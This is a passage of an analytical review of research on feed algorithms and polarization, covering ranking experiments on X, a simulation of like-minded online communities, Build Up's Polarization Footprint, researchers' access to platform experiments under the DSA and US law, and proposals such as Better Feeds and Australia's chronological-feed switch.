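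The two effects were about the same size, although one treatment cut exposure by 91% and the other raised it by only 23%. The intervals are wide enough that this similarity could be chance. The extra posts also went beyond the limit suggested in 2023, but they came from other participants' feeds and were shown for only a week.

In *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*, Becker (2025) rightly calls this some of the clearest evidence so far that algorithms shape polarization. But he is wrong that only the ranking changed, because some people also got extra posts. The study also didn't test whether engagement leads X to favour hostile posts. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that flagged posts got no more engagement than moderate political posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, so ranking by engagement may promote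 hostile posts along with other political posts.

Becker expects such small effects to become substantial over months or years. But the Prosocial Ranking Challenge lasted up to six months and narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties by only about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues describe this as similar to the 2.1-degree effect on X, although that figure covered only warmth toward the other party. The measures and feeds differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that effects keep growing.

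Participants became warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own. Their trust in people in general also rose slightly, by 1.7 points out of 100. Only two of the five alternative feeds significantly reduced polarization when analysed separately. Adding news from credible outlets reduced it by 0.044 standard deviations, and promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones reduced it by 0.042. Only about 40% of participants completed the final survey, but the researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups.

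Thorburn worked on another of the alternatives, Diverse Approval, which replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both the average Republican and the average Democrat would find valuable, interesting and engaging. A post needed a predicted score of at least 3 out of 5 for each party. The estimated effect on polarization was in the hoped-for direction but not statistically significant. Diverse Approval was also the only alternative that reduced time on X. The team hadn't systematically checked the language model's scores, so the result may reflect poor predictions more than a flaw in the idea.

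All five alternatives pointed toward less polarization, but the researchers and their judges had picked these five because they expected them to do some good. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford goes too far by taking the results to suggest that the platforms' algorithms are polarizing by default and that most others would be an improvement. Earlier experiments with Meta, which tried chronological feeds, fewer posts from like-minded sources and no reshared posts, found no effect on polarization. Stray and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in *Nature* that switched X users between algorithmic and chronological feeds and found no change in affective polarization. Changing which posts people see may reduce polarization only if the new posts are better.

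Neither experiment tested a whole feedback loop, but Stray and colleagues recorded 84 million likes, shares and other reactions. They plan to report in a companion study how people's engagement with political and toxic posts changed. That study could help show whether changed views lead to changed engagement, provided the analysis accounts for differences in the posts people were shown.

### Like-minded groups without an algorithm

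People can also end up among like-minded people without a recommender. *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (Törnberg, 2025) simulates 100 agents in 20 online communities. Each agent holds one of two opinions and never changes it. At every step, one agent encounters ten random members of its community and moves to another community if too few of them share its opinion.

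In an evenly mixed community, the chance that none of the ten agree is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, while the chance that at most one agrees is about 1.1%. Agents that leave only when nobody agrees therefore hardly ever move, and the communities stay mixed. But if agents also leave when only one of the ten agrees, enough of them move to upset the even mix. Each departure from the minority leaves its remaining members with fewer people who agree with them, so more of them leave, until almost every community has only one opinion.

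The paper's title overstates this a little, because the agents have a mild preference for agreement. The simulation also doesn't test how feeds affect beliefs, since it has no feeds and the agents' beliefs never change. Törnberg thinks the effect is unlikely on networks such as X or Facebook, where unfollowing someone doesn't make anybody else more likely to leave. But it could occur on forums and in chat groups, so researchers who find like-minded communities there can't assume that an algorithm created them.

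In *Hyperconnectivity, Not Isolation*, the media scholar Axel Bruns doubts that most people are isolated. He points to repeated findings that people who search for the same thing get much the same results. Partisans look for their opponents' views in order to attack or ridicule them. In 2009, visitors to the white supremacist site Stormfront were considerably more likely to read the *New York Times* than visitors to Yahoo! News were. Bruns thinks the real problem is too much information, too few barriers between mainstream and extremist material, and too many people who can't judge what they find.

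This is strong evidence against sealed bubbles, and Stray and colleagues used some of the same findings. It is weaker evidence against feedback loops, which can form without isolation. If somebody clicks on an opponent's posts to sneer at them, a recommender may count the clicks and show more of those posts, and the person may grow more hostile. Dislike, rather than agreement, would then drive the loop. Bruns's main remedy is better education in media and democracy, which he expects to take a generation.

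### The Polarization Footprint

Thorburn later helped design a measure for comparing whole platforms. The *Polarization Footprint Method* (2025), from the peacebuilding organization Build Up, combines three scores. The first is the percentage of posts and comments that express hostility toward a group, such as by stereotyping, dehumanizing or vilifying it. The second is the percentage of threads containing such language in which nobody challenges it. The third is how fragmented people's feeds are, based on how well seeing one popular account predicts which others a user will see. The method ranks the platforms on each score and adds up the ranks.

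The researchers tried it in Kenya in 2025 with a target of 5,000 people, 1,000 for each of five platforms. An app collected the first 100 posts in each person's feed and up to 100 comments on each post. Experts labelled 9,773 of the posts and comments by hand. Build Up's *The Kenya Polarization Footprint* (2025) gives these results, where lower numbers are better:

| Platform | Hostile posts and comments | Hostile threads with no challenge | Fragmentation | Sum of ranks |
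|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.52% | 74.58% | 26.9 | 6 |
| Instagram | 0.36% | 77.66% | 31.64 | 7 |
| TikTok | 0.53% | 73.6% | 35.04 | 8 |
| YouTube | 0.62% | 66.04% | 48.94 | 9 |
| X | 3.83% | 83.02% | 62.48 | 15 |

X is clearly the worst. The order of the others means little, because their confidence intervals for hostile posts overlap heavily. Facebook's share of hostile posts is only 0.01 percentage points lower than TikTok's, and if the two swapped places on that measure, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok would all tie on 7. The method also excludes speech in videos, so it may miss more hostility on TikTok and YouTube than on the other platforms.

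Build Up concludes that people who scroll through X are the most likely to become polarized. But the footprint measures what people see, which isn't enough to support that conclusion. In Build Up's own survey, Facebook users, like X users, reported more dislike of other parties, ethnicities and religions than users of the other platforms did, even though Facebook had the best footprint. Facebook might make people hostile in ways the footprint misses, or it might attract people who are already more hostile, and a one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

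Build Up's *Very Large Online Platforms* (2025) proposes using the footprint to assess risks under the DSA, and the method document raises the possibility of taxing platforms on it. The footprint suits a risk assessment better than a tax. A regulator can treat a high score as a sign that something is wrong, but the score doesn't separate what the algorithm did from what people chose to post and follow. Under the 2023 definition, separating them would require comparing two algorithms on the same platform.

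## 2024: Experiments on platforms and neglected kinds of regulation

Comparing two algorithms on the same platform is routine for the company that owns it and nearly impossible for anyone else. Large platforms run hundreds of experiments a week and rarely publish the results. In *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency* (June 2024), Thorburn and colleagues argue that regulators need access to such experiments more than they need documentation, data or code. They give four reasons:

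- Experiments can show whether a feed contributes to a harm at all. If it doesn't, restricting it burdens speech for nothing.
- Experiments can show which alternative design would do better, so that a law doesn't replace one bad feed with another.
- Good evidence would make public debate more specific. Instead of arguing about whether to blame social media for teenagers' distress, people could discuss which features affect which teenagers.
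- Regulators could set limits on effects instead of designs. A law against autoplay, for example, might ban harmless uses and miss whatever replaces autoplay. A limit on lost sleep would cover any feature that kept teenagers awake, but enforcing it would require regular measurements of what each platform causes.

Outsiders have other, limited ways to look for causes. Researchers can build a mock platform and pay people to use it, but people may behave differently on an app that none of their friends use. Browser extensions work on real feeds but not in phone apps, where people may do more than four-fifths of their scrolling. With user controls, such as X's choice between two feeds, researchers can compare only designs that the platform already offers. They can also look for natural experiments, such as Facebook's gradual rollout to American colleges, but this works for few questions, and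 statistical adjustments are a poor substitute for randomization.

Thorburn and his co-authors outline a law that would open the platforms to outside experiments. A scientific body such as the US National Science Foundation could choose the experiments, and research funders, the platforms or both could pay. Outside researchers would frame each study, and platform employees would help carry it out on the company's systems. Participants would usually have to consent explicitly, whereas platforms rely on their terms of service for their own tests.

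Simply forcing companies to publish their results could backfire, because a company that must disclose what it finds has a reason not to look for harm. Under a disclosure law, Facebook might never have run the internal tests described in the documents that Frances Haugen leaked. The authors therefore want outsiders to have some power to start experiments.

### What randomizing individuals can miss

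An experiment may give a misleading answer even with full access. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that experiments that randomize individuals measure effects on individuals, which can differ greatly from the effect on a society. They expect such experiments to usually underestimate society-wide effects.

Their clearest example is a Facebook experiment on voting. Messages that showed users how many others had voted produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 among those users' friends. Counting only the people who got the message would have missed more than four-fifths of the effect.

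Such spillovers can also distort the comparison. Suppose an algorithm adds ten hostile posts a day to a typical user's feed, four through how it ranks that feed and six by showing them to friends, who reshare them. Moving one user to a chronological feed removes only the first four, while changing the whole platform would remove all ten, so the experiment understates the effect of a platform-wide change by 60%.

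Experiments can also miss effects of past exposure that persist after the exposure stops. Someone who learned a language from an app will still speak it after a week without the app. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an experiment on X in which turning the algorithm on affected people who had been using the chronological feed, but turning it off did not affect people who were used to the algorithm.

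One remedy is to randomize whole groups of connected users. In the hypothetical example, if 80% of a user's friends also moved to the chronological feed, the experiment would remove about 8.8 of the ten hostile posts. Platforms have long used this method in their own product tests, but the academic collaborations with Meta on political effects randomized individuals. Group experiments are expensive and need many groups. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want researchers to combine them with observational data and theory.

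This objection weakens the first of the four reasons more than the second. A near-zero result can't show that a feed is harmless to society, so a regulator shouldn't treat it as proof that no law is needed. Experiments are still a good way to compare two designs, especially if researchers randomize groups. Outsiders can rarely do that at scale without the platform's help.

However, access on the platform's terms is not enough. In *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) describe a problem with Meta's research collaboration around the 2020 election. Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms, so the comparison group didn't see the usual feed. The published research didn't reveal this, and so made the platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were. An outside team would need a record of such changes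 as well as the right to run a test.

### Whether users would accept it

Users may not want to be experimented on. In *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, Straub reports that nearly 40% of users in his research valued transparency above every other feature of a social media experiment, including its purpose and impact. Many had ethical concerns about researchers deploying bots or sending private messages. He wants citizen juries and advisory boards to help design the experiments, and doubts that the public would trust ethical standards written without its involvement.

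These complaints are mostly about secrecy and deception, so they apply at least as strongly to the tests that companies already run. Publishing the plans and asking for consent would answer much of the criticism. But people who volunteer may differ from those who don't, and consent is hard to combine with group randomization. To change the feeds of a whole circle of friends, researchers must either get everyone's consent or experiment on people who never gave it. Thorburn and his co-authors don't resolve this conflict between the statistical benefits of group randomization and the need for consent.

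### Legal routes to experiments

Article 40 of the DSA lets vetted researchers request non-public data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. Thorburn and his co-authors expected it to cover the results of past experiments but probably not to require new ones. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), in force since 29 October 2025, supports that reading. It lists the results of A/B tests among the data researchers can request, but it also recognizes that a platform may be unable to supply data that doesn't exist, so researchers probably can't demand a test that nobody has run. Platforms can't automatically refuse a request by citing commercial interests. They must also publish catalogues of their data, which should help researchers who don't know what to ask for, but the catalogues needn't be complete.

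So far the route has produced very little. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes one team that requested TikTok data on the day the application portal opened. Nearly four months later, the team learned that its request had failed on five of seven counts, including proof of independence from commercial interests. In September 2026, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had yet to approve any application for non-public data and called the catalogues highly superficial, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

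Audits are the other European route to experiments on platforms. The EU's audit rules allow for "tests", which they define to include experiments, and the authors urged auditors to run randomized trials. But the definition also covers simpler checks, so an auditor can satisfy it without randomizing anyone. It is still unclear whether any auditor has run a randomized trial. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the annual documents legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Tech Policy Press has built a searchable library of them, which should make it easier to check.

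In the US, the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would require platforms to cooperate with research projects approved by the National Science Foundation. When the article appeared, the bill was stalled in the Senate and its text did not mention experiments. Minnesota had just gone further on disclosure with its Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, which was due to take effect on 1 July 2025 and requires platforms to release results of experiments they have run. The article left open whether the law would survive legal challenges, and a later ruling gave some reason for doubt. In September 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that part of a California law probably violated the First Amendment by making platforms report how they moderate categories such as hate speech. Minnesota may have a stronger case because test results are more factual than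 a company's definition of hate speech, but its law also compels companies to speak.

Making a platform change someone's feed is even harder. *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided four weeks after the article appeared, concerned Texas and Florida laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own content standards to a feed, and that a government may not "alter a private speaker's own editorial choices" to achieve a better balance of views. An experiment that reranks posts for some users alters those choices, even if academics design it and it lasts a month.

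The majority left open what protection, if any, applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. Oddly, a company that ranked purely by predicted clicks might have a weaker free speech claim than one that also demoted abuse and clickbait. Since all the large platforms do some of both, courts would have to examine each feed in detail.

Thorburn and his co-authors concluded that direct mandates for experiments might be possible only outside the US. They saw one indirect way to bring about experiments in the US: a platform might run one to defend itself if users sued it for breaking a promise to them not to cause some harm.

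### Two maps of social media

If American law leaves little room to dictate what a feed shows, lawmakers need other options. *Underexplored Ways to Regulate Social Media* (August 2024) looks for them using two maps from Lubin and colleagues' longer study for the MIT Science Policy Review. The maps are meant to help policymakers start from a harm and find the easiest place to intervene. They are descriptive, and the study doesn't recommend any one law.

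The first map describes social media as an architecture of connected components for creating accounts, posting, recommending, viewing, targeting advertisements, messaging and storing data. A law can change what people do by changing what a component allows or how much effort it takes to use. Existing proposals had concentrated on advertising, data storage and the content people post.

The other map treats social media as a market in which people exchange attention, information and money, with the platform as broker. This is different from the market in which Instagram competes with TikTok. On this view, harms are market failures, which governments can correct with taxes, property rights, liability and similar tools. Most regulation of this kind had consisted of compliance duties, privacy rights and liability.

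In theory, any intervention should fit on both maps. On the architecture map, autoplay is a setting that a law could switch off by default. On the market map, it is a way to get attention that users might not choose to give, and a government could tax the time it adds. The maps are for comparing options like these, and switching autoplay off is clearly simpler than the tax.

### Neglected design rules

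Rules on **account creation** could require age checks on a user's device, or stronger proof that a real person is behind an account, even if the account is publicly anonymous. These rules could reduce scams and foreign manipulation as well as keep out children. The main difficulty is privacy, since a platform can't identify children without checking adults too. Governments have nevertheless moved quickly. The October 2026 events listed in *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Taha, 2026) include a Turkish regulation that requires social networks to verify ages and bar children under 15.

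**Interface** rules would target features that encourage excessive use, whatever the content. Companies reply that design is speech. Lubin and colleagues think a law could separate design from speech if it weighed harms against costs, but the distinction is hard to make. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), a federal appeals court blocked a California rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. A settlement avoids the dispute over speech because the company agrees to the change. In August 2026, Meta accepted default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for American teenagers, subject to court approval. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures work. One way to test the limits would be to introduce them first for randomly chosen groups of teenagers.

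A law on recommenders could set standards for effects on mental health or push platforms to use signals other than engagement. *Moody* is the main obstacle. The article says no US rules on recommenders had passed outside Texas and Florida, but it overlooks New York's law restricting "addictive feeds" for minors, adopted that June. California adopted a similar law in September. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court declined to block California's limits on personalized feeds because whether a feed counts as expression depends on how it works.

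### Neglected market rules

A **tax** could make platforms pay for harm they cause to others, and a subsidy could reward benefits. To set the rate, a government would need to know how much polarization or poor mental health each platform causes, which, according to the experiments article, nobody can reliably measure from outside. Lubin and colleagues suggest taxing digital advertising revenue instead and spending the money on local journalism and mental health services. This tax is far easier to calculate, but it gives a platform no reason to improve its feed, because reducing harm doesn't lower the tax. Taxes on mostly American companies also provoke retaliation. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, just before the first payments were due, to restart trade talks with the US.

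**Competition** rules would make it easier to leave a platform. Many people stay because their friends are there, so a better rival can't attract them one by one. Interoperability would let users of different services contact each other, data portability would let them take their data with them when they switch, and middleware would let outside software rank or filter their feeds. Lubin and colleagues propose that American governments buy only from companies that meet interoperability standards, that states refuse to enforce contracts that forbid reverse engineering for interoperability, and that the law protect developers who connect to a platform without its permission. But a person's feed is full of other people's posts, and those people never agreed to share them with the new service. Utah's Digital Choice Act, passed in 2025, requires social media companies to support both data portability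 and interoperability.

**Direct provision** avoids most of the constitutional problems, because governments may speak for themselves. They already fund weather forecasts, health advice and public broadcasters, and could pay for more public media with a strong online presence. The obstacles are trust and money. Lubin and colleagues hope participatory journalism could improve trust. In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion it had set aside for public broadcasting. The article doesn't discuss a further practical limit, which is that a public broadcaster posting on Facebook still depends on Facebook's ranking to reach people there.

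### Better Feeds and the off switch

The most detailed plan for regulating recommenders came in March 2025 with the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, whose 16 authors include Thorburn, Stray and Lubin. The report calls for feeds to serve "long-term user value", meaning what people would choose on reflection. Platforms would have to publish their data sources, their ranking weights and the measures they use to judge their product teams. They would also have to offer a choice of feeds, at least one designed for long-term value, and make such a feed the default for minors. If a platform didn't know enough about what benefits minors in the long run, it would have to give them a non-personalized feed.

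The plan also requires permanent "holdout" experiments. A platform would exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish how those users compared with everyone else, and have an independent auditor check the results. These experiments would catch slow effects that tests of a week or two miss, like the eventual loss of activity when Facebook removed its quality scores. They also give the platform less reason to avoid looking for harm, because it has to keep testing. And since the company chooses both versions of its feed, a holdout interferes less with its editorial choices than an experiment designed by outsiders.

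But the company could still measure only retention and ignore well-being. Outside the US, the authors would therefore also require platforms to measure harm to people at risk. A holdout also shows only what the year's changes did. If the feed was already harmful when the year began, both groups keep that harm. And if the platform assigns users individually, spillovers will blur the comparison, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn. (Arvind Narayanan is an author of both works.)

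Most feed laws are simpler. New York and California restrict personalized feeds for minors unless a parent agrees. The DSA requires very large platforms to offer everyone an option that doesn't rely on profiling. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, added in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that platforms should present the options equally, avoid nudging users toward profiling, and stop collecting data to profile them while the non-profiling option is on.

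Australia published a draft Digital Duty of Care bill on 8 September 2026, and the bill followed in October. The government promoted it partly with a promise, "My Feed, My Way", that people aged 16 and over could switch from recommendations to a chronological feed of accounts they follow. In *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix*, Angus, Burgess and Third (2026) support the duty of care but object that a chronological feed still needs rules about what to include and remove. They think the important question is what a feed optimizes for. Their example is YouTube, which spaces out videos, such as make-up tutorials, that might harm teenagers who watch many of them. Australians under 16 no longer benefit from this because of the country's age restrictions.

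The evidence mostly supports the critics. In Facebook's 2020 test, the chronological feed cut the time people spent but gave them a larger share of posts from untrustworthy sources. It might suit someone who wants to scroll less, but not someone who wants better posts. Few people use controls, so a switch that is off by default will leave most feeds unchanged. Cooper and Arnao (2025) make a similar case for better defaults in *Fixing the Feeds*, but both helped write *Better Feeds*, so this isn't independent support.

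One advantage of an off switch is that a regulator can easily check whether it exists and works. Checking that a feed serves long-term value is much harder, because companies' predictions of users' survey answers are rough and a company could choose whichever measure makes it look best. The published weights and audited holdouts in *Better Feeds* are meant to expose that, so a law that copied only the improved default would be much weaker. Australia's September draft did not specify its "user empowerment tools", and the final rules could still require more than two feeds. Angus and colleagues suggest, for example, letting people name the sources they value most.
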